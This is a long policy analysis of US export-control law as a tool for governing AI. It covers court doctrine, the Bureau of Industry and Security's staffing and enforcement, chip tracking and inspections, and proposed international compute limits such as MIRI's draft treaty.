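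The votes also favor the government. A challenger who relied on the doctrine alone could expect at most three votes, because three justices think it does not apply to foreign affairs and three others, Kagan's group, did not rely on it. To win, the challenger would have to persuade Kagan's group that the ordinary meaning of the Act does not cover the control.

The major questions doctrine also conflicts with the test in *Changji*, because when a statute is unclear, the government loses under the doctrine but the challenger loses under *Changji*. The companies that fought the tariffs did not have this problem, because IEEPA contains no equivalent of section 4821(a). Nobody knows which one a court would follow in an export control case. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, expects the tariff ruling to affect executive power well beyond trade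 but considers the doctrine's future unsettled.

### Two predictions

Cremean predicts that courts will uphold export controls on AI. She relies on the FedEx case and on older cases in which defendants argued, nearly always without success, that export rules were unconstitutionally vague, including one defendant who had sent tires for F-14 fighter jets to Iran without a license. The support for her prediction is stronger than she suggests. She calls FedEx the only challenge to the 2018 Act, but the D.C. Circuit decided *Changji* in the government's favor 11 days after FedEx lost its appeal. She also describes the courts' standard as "arbitrary and capricious," the APA test, which is harder for the government to meet than the one Katsas applied. However, these cases involved packages and aircraft parts that plainly left the country, so they provide little evidence of whether a court would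 accept a new definition of "export."

Mark and Scher predict that the government will need new legislation to license AI the way it approves drugs and aircraft, with approvals covering the training of models, the release of weights and access over the internet. They have "no doubt" that this would raise a major question, and point out that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They wrote before the tariff ruling and were mostly thinking about controls inside the United States. Their conclusion that existing powers cannot support approval requirements is right for a training run in Texas but goes too far for closed weights sent abroad, since Congress already requires the government to control exports of technology.

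Which prediction fits a given control depends on how closely it resembles ordinary export licensing. Three hypothetical rules show the difference.

#### A chip cap for one country

Suppose BIS licenses no more than 50,000 advanced chips for Brazil because it has evidence that a group there is using them to design pathogens. Cremean's prediction fits this rule well. Chips are items, shipping them to Brazil is an export, and preventing the spread of biological weapons is one of the Act's purposes. BIS already caps each seller's H200-class shipments to China at half of that seller's US volume.

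A chip company could object that 50,000 is an arbitrary number or that the evidence is weak, but courts probably wouldn't consider either objection, and the rule would almost certainly survive. It might fail if BIS demanded a payment for each license, or if a company could show that officials were punishing it for something it had said.

#### A worldwide chip cap

Suppose BIS sets a yearly limit on all advanced chips sold outside the United States, wherever they are made, in order to slow AI development everywhere. If the limit blocked 3 million chips a year, at $30,000 to $50,000 per chip when sold in a server, the lost sales would total $90 billion to $150 billion a year. Roberts's examples of earlier major questions included a pandemic eviction ban worth nearly $50 billion and the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt. A worldwide limit would therefore be large enough to count as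 a major question.

A safety-based control would also be new. The nearest precedent is the AI Diffusion Rule, but nobody tested it in court, so it is weak evidence of what the Act allows. Challengers would add that Congress told the President to "maintain" American leadership in technology, and that slowing American chip companies would weaken that leadership.

The cap would probably still survive, because BIS would be using the licensing power Congress gave it on goods it normally licenses. The duty to maintain leadership is mandatory, but too vague to be the kind of clear prohibition Katsas required. The risk would be greater at the Supreme Court, where Kagan's group might conclude that BIS was pursuing a goal outside the Act's purposes. BIS could reduce that risk by tying the cap to an agreement with other governments. The agreement would give the cap a purpose that Congress named, and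 the President's own power to negotiate treaties might persuade Gorsuch to apply the doctrine less strictly.

#### A license for every foreign user of a model

Finally, BIS could turn the June 2026 letter into a general rule that requires a license before any foreign person may use a model above some level of ability. Mark and Scher's prediction fits this rule better, because using a model over the internet is probably not an export. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that if access is not a "release" of technology, Commerce had no authority to cut off foreign nationals inside the United States.

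The government would still have one good argument. Katsas relied on section 4813(a)(16), the department's general power to carry out the Act, to support BIS's human-rights listings. Officials could use the same provision to argue that controlling access is necessary to stop controlled technology from leaking through a model's answers. If a judge found that the Act doesn't address access, *Changji* would support the government's position.

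But a general power to carry out the Act does not obviously include a power over activities the Act leaves out. In *Changji* the government was still restricting exports, and the dispute was about its reasons. A rule on users would extend the controls to a service that BIS had long said was outside them. Challengers could point to that history as a sign that the power was new, which Roberts treated as significant in the tariff case. They could also cite IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, which section 4813(b) of the 2018 Act applies to export controls. If the exemption covers AI models, it could be the specific prohibition that *Changji* requires. They would have a separate First Amendment claim, which section 4821(a) does not remove.

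This rule is the most likely to fail, though a district judge who followed *Changji* closely might uphold it. BIS would have a stronger case if it required licenses only for customers who showed signs of copying a model or seeking controlled weapons technology, because those cases come much closer to an actual transfer.

### How judges treated the Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Judges have already weighed national-security claims against an AI company, though not under the 2018 Act. During its dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations.

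In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one of the two designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other, 2–1. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

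The September ruling supports Cremean's view that judges defer when officials invoke national security, even against a well-funded American company. But the ruling concerned a supply-chain designation, which affects what the military buys, and governments usually have more freedom to choose their own suppliers than to restrict private sales. It is therefore only indirect evidence that courts would uphold an export control, and the dissent shows that deference has limits.

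The August ruling may be more useful to AI companies. Retaliation is a constitutional claim, so a company could bring it against an export control despite section 4821(a), and its success would depend on why officials acted. A private letter to one company is therefore riskier for the government than a general rule, particularly if the two have recently quarreled. After the June letter, Anthropic could have pointed to the earlier order that federal agencies stop using its models, to the Defense Secretary's public celebration, and to rival companies with similar models that received no letter. A published rule that applied the same test to every developer would leave a company with much less evidence of retaliation.

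## Can the Commerce Department run such a system?

The Commerce Department has most of the legal powers that a safety system for exports would need, but not enough staff to run one. BIS decides about 30,000 license applications a year, takes longer to decide them than it did in 2023, and has more smuggling leads than its agents can follow. With more people, it could count chips and inspect data centers abroad, but it would have to rely on another office to judge whether a model is dangerous.

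### Budget and staff

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked Congress for $303 million and 830 positions for fiscal year 2026, according to its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* puts its actual 2026 budget at $235 million. The administration wants to nearly double that for 2027.

| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
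|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials posted abroad | 25 | 65 |

In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told a House committee in July that his enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger." Even a tenfold increase would mean about 3,000 positions, so the full request would fall well short of his standard.

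Almost none of the new money would go to licensing, according to *More Guards, No Guides*, by the law firm Sheppard Mullin. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Export Controls* (2025) that Export Administration, the unit that handles licensing, had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. Over roughly the same period, the number of license applications BIS processed in a year rose from 24,782 to 37,943, or from about 114 per position to about 174.

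Nearly a fifth of the unit then left. TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation from April 2026, reported that the departures included at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licenses. A person familiar with the agency said that many of those who left were disgruntled, and that BIS aimed to add 100 staff by July. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last attempted one in 2016, so nobody could say with much confidence how many people BIS needed for its current work, let alone for a larger job.

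### Backlogs

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The average in 2023 was 38 days. BIS gives an average of 60 days for 2024, so most of the increase came before President Trump returned to office and before the recent departures. But Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), blamed the present leadership for the slowdown.

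The average probably understates the problem because it leaves out applications that BIS has not yet decided, however long they have been waiting. The US-China Business Council (2026), a trade association, surveyed companies and found that some applications had been pending for one to two years. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56% of respondents reported average waits of more than 180 days. Only 31 exporters gave substantive answers, and frustrated companies may have been more likely to reply, so the CSIS survey is better evidence that very long waits exist than of how common they are.

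According to Bloomberg's sources, Kessler has insisted since 2025 on being able to review and veto nearly every license, which his predecessors rarely did. The person familiar with the agency denied that tighter control had caused a backlog, and blamed the fall in processed licenses partly on a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% drop in applications.

Staff shortages do not fully explain BIS's inactivity. Warren wrote that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 9, 2025, and cited reports that it had declined to list more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. S&P Global described the gap in listings as the longest since 2008. BIS had added 142 entities earlier in 2025, so it had the capacity to make listings. A better-funded BIS could be just as inactive on AI safety if its leaders had other priorities.

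### Powers and penalties

Section 4820 of the 2018 Act gives BIS most of the powers a safety inspector would want. Officials can:

- demand records and other information from people subject to the Act, by subpoena if necessary
- inspect a foreign buyer before granting a license, and check the goods after they arrive
- run undercover investigations, search shipments, seize goods and make arrests
- temporarily bar a company from exporting

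The Commerce Department can also attach conditions to licenses, as earlier examples showed. Willful violators face up to 20 years in prison and fines of up to $1 million. The maximum civil fine is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

Fines based on the value of a sale suit chips better than models. BIS fined Applied Materials $252 million, the legal maximum, for sending chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List. If BIS controlled model weights again, a laboratory might copy its weights to its own servers in Tokyo without a license. There would be no sale, so the maximum fine might be the law's fixed amount, which would barely affect a large AI company. The threat of losing its right to export would matter much more to the company.

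BIS imposed $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. However, one settlement, with the chip design software company Cadence, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. Total fines are therefore a poor measure of how many violators BIS catches. Its agents also have a lot of work besides AI. The annual report includes convictions of people who sent guns and drones to Mexico, aircraft parts to Venezuela and a precision grinding machine to Russia.

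The largest chip case suggests how much can get past export controls. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, with conspiring to ship $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. The charges are unproven, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified on December 3 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

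### No fees and little disclosure

Section 4815(c) of the U.S. Code bars BIS from charging a fee for submitting, processing or considering a license application, so it depends on Congress for its budget each year, however many chips it has to track. A fee of $100 on each of the roughly 879,000 chips that BIS recently approved for export to China would have raised about $88 million, or 72% of this year's enforcement budget. Congress could lift the ban, but it would have to tie the fee to the cost of the service, or the fee could count as an unconstitutional export tax.

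The other gap is the lack of public information. Section 4820(h) keeps license applications and decisions confidential unless the Commerce Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. Companies have good reasons to want this, since an application can reveal their customers and prices. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking whether a license for a large data center contains any safety conditions.

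Congress can see more because it may request the confidential records. An August 2025 law also requires yearly reports to Congress on end-use checks and on license applications involving listed companies, according to Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). End-use checks are visits or inquiries to confirm who has a product and what they are doing with it.

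Even other departments have had trouble keeping track of license conditions. Defense Department officials told GAO that BIS had removed conditions from seven licenses after the interagency committee agreed to those conditions. The officials found out only when they looked up the old licenses as precedents. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five, and said that the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made or did not apply to the transaction. Those removals may have been harmless, but a safety system that relied on license conditions would need a rule against dropping them without telling the agency that asked for them. GAO recommended that BIS consult the other agencies before removing conditions.

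### Counting chips and checking data centers

A safety regime would have three main tasks, and BIS has very different amounts of experience with them.

| Task | What BIS does now | What a safety regime would add |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Collects quantities from license applicants and some exporters | A running record of each chip, including resales |
| Checking data centers | Makes end-use checks on buyers of every kind of product | Repeated visits to the same sites, and checks on how owners use the chips |
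| Judging a model's dangerous capabilities | Relies on another Commerce office | Tests of each advanced model before a license |

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. Officers at US embassies and consulates made about 88% of the checks, or roughly 65 for each of the 25 officials now abroad.

To compare that with a compute cap, suppose inspectors had to visit every AI data center outside the United States and China twice a year. Epoch AI's estimates, described earlier, imply that countries other than those two have about 18% of the world's 44 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 8 million. The number of sites to inspect depends on the average number of chips at each site.

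| Average chips per site | Sites | Visits per year | Compared with BIS's 1,840 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | 1,600 | 0.9 times |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 4 times |
| 760 (the November 2026 threshold) | 10,500 | 21,000 | 11 times |

If BIS got its 65 officers and each kept up the present pace, they would make about 4,200 checks a year. That would be enough to cover the 800 large sites on top of today's work, but not 4,000 smaller ones. BIS could instead focus on the sites that could do the largest training runs. At most 160 sites could hold 50,000 chips each, and visiting each one four times a year would take 640 checks.

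Each visit would probably take longer than an ordinary check, but inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a tenth of a site's chips were missing, an inspector who checked 29 serial numbers chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, because the chance that all 29 are present is 0.9²⁹, about 5%. If only 1% were missing, the inspector would need to check about 300. The method works only if the owner cannot choose which chips to show or bring in replacements before the visit. BIS also needs the host government and the buyer to let its officers in, though it can restrict further shipments to a buyer who refuses.

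### Who would judge a model's risks?

CAISI, which already tests models for the government, is part of the Commerce Department, so Secretary Lutnick could give it a formal role in licensing without a new law. The U.S. Code calls for "appropriate" federal agencies to take part in licensing.

For example, a developer that wanted to send an advanced model's weights to Japan could apply to BIS and give CAISI access to the model. CAISI would then have 30 days to report, the same deadline as the other reviewing departments. BIS would decide on the license and write its conditions. CAISI finished its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 within a few weeks in June and July 2026, so 30 days seems feasible for one model at a time. There would be far fewer models than the 30,500 license applications, but reviewing each one would require specialists whom BIS does not have.

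CAISI would also need help from other agencies. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and already reviews export licenses, so it could judge whether a model helps with nuclear weapons. The National Security Agency is the natural judge of hacking abilities, since Trump's June order gave its director that role. Judging biological weapons risks would probably require health agencies, which do not normally review chip licenses. No department has decades of experience with loss of control, and CAISI is probably the closest thing to an expert agency.

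The Commerce Secretary is also responsible for promoting American exports, and could overrule CAISI or ignore its report to let a sale go through. Sending the report to the other departments would help, because they can appeal. No such review took place before the June 2026 letter to Anthropic. Officials in other departments told GAO that, even for ordinary licenses, they had sometimes recommended a denial just to trigger the dispute process and see the full file.

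### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Chips that report their location could reduce the number of visits BIS has to make. Officials already track some shipments by hand. *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (Reason, 2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in shipments they thought likely to end up in China.

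CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) compared several methods and favored the timed-response check described earlier, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It recommended making a single organization responsible for knowing where each chip should be and having a third party certified by BIS run the servers. CSET expected such a system to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive at a "feasible but non-trivial cost," but warned that the limitations had received too little attention. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), put the likely cost of a software-only version below $1 million for several years, not including agents to investigate the results.

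Those agents could be the bottleneck. If a system checked 2 million chips and one in a thousand returned a suspicious result, BIS would receive 2,000 alerts from one round of checks, more than the number of end-use checks it makes in a year. Many alerts would come from the same buildings, so there would be fewer investigations than alerts, but Kessler's agents already have more leads than they can handle. Location checks would help them target their work better but wouldn't reduce their workload.

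The Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking compulsory. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), the Commerce Department would have to require, within a year of enactment, that advanced chips sent abroad have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The department could choose among several mechanisms, including location signals and "periodic" audits.

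Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that periodic visits don't have to be surprise visits, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The objection is sound because random sampling fails if the owner has time to borrow chips. The department could fix this by requiring short-notice inspections in the rule.

The industry disagrees about whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. On November 30 the company announced that it would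 require foreign firms that rent out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits, making it hard to argue that tracking is impossible.

Under the 2025 version of the bill, companies would keep the location data and tell the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill. This might be enough to catch smugglers, but to enforce a compute cap, BIS would need regular totals for each country and company, including chips that are where they should be.

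The bill is close to passing. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Senate Banking chairman Tim Scott agreed on December 3 to add it and two other bills to the annual defense bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but as of December 4 the leaders had not released the final text of this one. One of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.

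Even if the bill passes, its March wording would not require tracking for chips that stay in American data centers.

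## Could US controls support an international limit on AI?

US export controls could enforce part of an international limit on AI. BIS could refuse chips to countries that stayed outside an agreement and attach the agreement's terms to chips sold to countries that joined. It could not impose the same limit on American companies at home. People who want an agreement disagree about whether controls on China make a deal with China more or less likely.

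### Working with other governments under the 2018 Act

Congress expected export controls to work best when several countries share them. It declared in section 4811 of the U.S. Code that the United States should join multilateral agreements on export controls and take "all the necessary steps" to have other governments adopt and enforce matching controls. Section 4812(b)(3) requires the President to seek the cooperation of other governments.

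Both provisions are about persuading other countries to adopt controls like those of the United States. They would help a negotiator who wanted Japan to stop selling a chipmaking machine to a country outside an agreement, but not one who promised that American companies would stop training larger models. The next paragraph of section 4812 also directs the President to maintain American leadership in technology.

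A binding agreement would still make a control easier to justify. Section 4811 lets BIS restrict an export for foreign policy reasons only if this is necessary to further the policy "significantly." The same sentence also allows controls that are necessary to fulfill a "declared" international obligation, with no requirement of significance. If the United States had formally agreed to keep chips from non-members, BIS would only have to show that its rule carried out the agreement. An informal promise between leaders might not count as an obligation, so BIS might still have to meet the foreign policy test.

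To put an agreement into effect, BIS could take four steps:

1. Sort countries into members and non-members, much as it sorted them into three groups for the AI Diffusion Rule.
2. Apply a presumption of denial to chips for non-members.
3. Approve chips for members on the condition that buyers declare where the chips are, admit inspectors and stay under the training limit.
4. Use the foreign direct product rule to apply the same terms to chips from factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

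An agreement that included China would also require BIS to change its export policy, because it now treats China as an arms-embargoed destination. BIS could do this for chips by regulation, as it did for the H200 in January 2026. But if Congress passes the AI Overwatch Act, the Act's temporary ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China would have to end before American negotiators could offer those chips in return for China accepting a limit.

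### What a treaty would add

A treaty would add enforcement by other governments as well as a clear purpose. Wolf expects unilateral controls to lose their effect as foreign companies replace American parts and tools, and argues that lasting controls need the agreement of every country that produces the technology. If the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea all refused to supply a country outside the treaty, their companies would gain nothing by removing American content from their products.

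A treaty would not give BIS power over training inside the United States. Congress would probably have to pass a new law, as it has done for earlier agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. After the Montreal Protocol, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to allow bans on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1998 it passed a law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Commerce Department wrote regulations to make American companies comply. The department therefore has experience enforcing a treaty inside American companies, but under a statute separate from export control law.

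### A draft agreement with numbers

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that thinks AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction if anyone builds it before learning how to control it. In November 2025 they published a draft treaty to stop that from happening. The United States and China would lead the coalition and could each veto its decisions. The draft has four main numerical limits:

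- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Anyone who plans a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations must report it first, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.
- Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, must keep them in declared facilities that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

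The limit on chips supports the limits on training. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s working with 8-bit numbers at half speed would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone could therefore exceed the 10²² limit with undeclared chips, but exceeding the 10²⁴ limit would be impractical.

These limits are much stricter than any that BIS has set. BIS's abandoned control on model weights began at 10²⁶ training operations, a hundred times the threshold of MIRI's ban. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is also above MIRI's threshold. Chip controls would also have to become much tighter. A Chinese company can rent about 760 H100s at one foreign data center under the November 2026 rule, and these could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 38 days at 40% of full speed. The 50,000 H100s that the AI Diffusion Rule allowed each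 middle-group country could do the same in 14 hours.

BIS can legally lower its thresholds, but requiring a license for every purchase of 17 chips would bring in far more applications than its staff could handle. BIS would need to exempt sales that the coalition was already tracking.

The table compares the main duties in MIRI's draft with what BIS could do under the 2018 Act.

| Duty | Could BIS enforce it abroad? | Could BIS enforce it at home? |
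|---|---|---|
| Refuse AI chips and chipmaking machines to non-members | Yes, as it does now for some countries | Not applicable |
| Track every sale and movement of AI chips | Partly, through licenses for exports, reexports and transfers | No |
| Keep clusters above 16 H100s in declared facilities | Yes, as a license condition | No |
| Ban training above 10²⁴ operations | Yes, as a license condition or a rule on end uses | No |
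| Limit how many AI chips factories make each year | Only by withholding American equipment from them | No |
| Stop research that brings superintelligence closer | Only by restricting exports of unpublished technology | Only when a foreign person would receive the technology |

Even abroad, BIS could enforce these duties only on chips subject to US export controls, so Chinese companies that use Chinese chips would mostly be beyond its reach. License conditions also bind only buyers who need a license, and a company in Ireland that already owns thousands of chips didn't need one to buy them. BIS could reach such companies by treating a very large training run as a new end use that requires a license, as it now does when a data center starts renting to Chinese companies on a large scale.

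The restrictions on research are the hardest part for export law to support. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁴ in a little over four years, which would bring it below the ban's threshold. MIRI therefore wants to restrict the research behind these improvements. The 2018 Act gives BIS no power over an American researcher who tells an American colleague about a better training method, and the EAR do not cover published methods.

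Sharing records could also be a problem. Members would have to submit a register of their chips at least every 90 days, listing locations and, where possible, serial numbers. BIS could collect much of this from foreign buyers, but the Act's confidentiality rule could limit what it shared with other members.

The draft agreement responds to violations first with trade restrictions and sanctions, and allows sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort. Export controls would be among the mildest ways to enforce it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI." The full draft therefore fits badly with a statute that orders the President to maintain that lead. BIS could more easily justify the part that keeps chips away from non-members.

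### Other proposals

Some proposals would allow very large training runs, but only under international control. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty ideas, describes a plan by Bilge for a joint laboratory that would develop all models trained with more than 10²³ operations, and one by Miotti and Wasil for a multinational consortium with a threshold of 10²⁴. Under either plan, BIS could approve chips for the shared laboratory and deny them to other foreign projects of that size, but it could not stop an American company from training its own model in the United States.

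*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft treaty that borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls the October 2022 chip rules the beginnings of an unofficial non-proliferation regime and proposes to build on them with a "Secure Chips Agreement." Such an agreement would mainly concern chips and chipmaking equipment, so BIS could carry out much more of it than of MIRI's.

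Any of these agreements could fail if a member left after building up its chip supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it seems difficult to protect shared export controls against a country that later decides to break them. MIRI's draft partly addresses this by restricting chipmaking machines more tightly than chips. Members could normally buy chips, which last only a few years, from each other. They would need the consent of both the United States and China to buy chipmaking machines, since a factory could keep producing chips after its government left the agreement.

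### The case for building on existing controls

Supporters of US export controls can argue that the controls give the United States something to offer countries that join an international limit. Under MIRI's draft agreement, members can buy and make AI chips under supervision, and non-members cannot. Countries would gain little from joining if they could buy the chips anyway.

The United States has already used export controls in bargaining with China, though to get minerals and not a limit on AI. It paused the affiliates rule in return for China suspending its rare earth restrictions.

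Existing controls also give officials a reason to develop the verification methods that an agreement would need. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways to check where chips are, whether their users are legitimate and what the chips are doing. They focus on methods that could be ready in about a year, which they say could also help to monitor future international agreements. Because BIS has so few staff, they favor methods in which exporters and outside auditors do much of the work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists chips exported to places that the US government does not trust among the likely first uses for verification built into hardware. Honest buyers there could use it to prove that they were obeying their license conditions.

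Another advantage of border controls, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out, is that they can stop a dangerous build-up of computing power before it happens, whereas rules on how people use their chips apply only after the chips have arrived.

Supporters can argue that the controls are useful whether AI alignment (making AI reliably do what its developers intend) turns out to be easy or hard. If alignment is easy, the main remaining dangers come from people who misuse AI, and controls can keep the best chips away from some of them. If it is hard, governments may need to stop large training runs, and controls could help them learn where the chips are, which they will need to know.

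The second half of that argument depends on the United States accepting limits too. If alignment is hard and only China slows down, American companies could still build a system that nobody can control, without having used the extra time the controls provided.

### The case against

Opponents reply that controls aimed at China make a joint limit look like containment. BIS openly aimed its November 2026 rule at AI training by companies from countries such as China, so a Chinese official could reasonably suspect the same motive behind a later American proposal to limit training. *US bid to extend China tech curbs* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes US policy as a push to contain China's chip industry and quotes experts who say that restrictions only make China stronger. The article is better evidence of Beijing's public message than of what its negotiators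 would accept.

The design of the limit could ease some of this suspicion. If an agreement froze each country's stock of chips, the United States would keep about seven times as much computing power as China, by Epoch AI's estimates. A limit on the size of training runs would apply equally to both countries, and would constrain American companies more because they train many of the largest models. MIRI's proposal limits the size of training runs and would also give China a veto.

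Opponents also object that verification tools built for export controls may not suit an international agreement. The hardware paper that describes exports as an early use for these tools also notes that one country can enforce its own controls with a mechanism that other countries don't trust. An agreement between rivals would need mechanisms that both could trust, and Chinese inspectors would have little reason to accept tracking software that Nvidia designed for audits by the US government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that today's controls do not themselves provide a way to check how buyers use chips, detect diversion through third countries or stop restricted users from renting equivalent computing power. Existing controls may lead to funding for the first versions of the tools, but engineers from both countries would have to work on the versions for a treaty.

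The third objection is that the United States will run out of leverage before it starts to negotiate. It has already given some away. By May 2026, BIS had approved more than 879,000 AI chips for China under conditions that did not limit training. The United States also loses leverage each time China replaces an American chip with one of its own.

### China's chips and models

China is replacing American chips quickly, but it does not have enough of its own. In June, Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that the two companies were set to dominate China's market for AI servers as Nvidia retreated. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, analysts expect Chinese chips to meet almost all domestic demand. But a large share of sales does not mean there are enough chips. Peddie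 (2026) reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that in September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand.

Huawei's chips remain slower than Nvidia's best. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that the Ascend 960 would go on sale in 2027 and that Huawei was exploring markets in Malaysia and Egypt. Sales there would matter for a global cap because BIS cannot make Huawei attach safety conditions to them.

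Chinese models are closer to the American frontier than Chinese chips are. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A year later, the best Chinese models are still only months behind. Controls have therefore not given the United States a long lead that it could use to proceed more cautiously. They may still have kept the gap from closing, but nobody can observe how fast Chinese laboratories would have advanced with unlimited American chips.

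It is also unclear how much of China's chip industry is a reaction to US controls. Deng attributes Nvidia's retreat both to geopolitics and to Beijing's push for self-reliance. Wolf says that Congress wrote the emerging technologies provision of the 2018 Act largely in response to Chinese policies that included subsidies for critical industries, so those policies predate the 2022 chip controls. Supporters can fairly conclude that China would have built its own chips anyway, but the controls probably sped this up by giving Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers who could not buy the best foreign chips.

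The evidence suggests that the US has leverage over China but is losing it, which favors negotiating soon rather than simply tightening the controls and waiting. China may also be gaining leverage. In October 2026 it drafted its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, so each side could have controls to give up in a deal.

### How allies have responded

Any agreement on chips would need the Netherlands, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government objected to US restrictions in 2023 but began to limit exports of ASML's advanced machines the same year. It has tightened those rules several times, according to *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026).

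The two governments are now in an open dispute over the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill that senators introduced in April 2026. According to *Roundup* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency, the bill would give the US government 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment. If an ally had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to that country's equipment. Japan would face the same deadline. In late November, supporters in Congress were trying to attach the bill to the annual defense bill.

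The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on November 26 that if the bill passed, his government would ask the US administration not to enforce it. He said ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Four days later, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026). Germany has its own stake because ASML depends on two German suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf. The EU's trade chief, Maros Sefcovic, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed." By December 4, the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, had announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

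American pressure has worked on the Netherlands before, so the bill might lead to the stricter controls its sponsors want. But a safety agreement would have to last for years and would depend on Dutch officials to inspect shipments and refuse sales that ASML wanted to make. They would probably do this more willingly for a limit they had helped to write.

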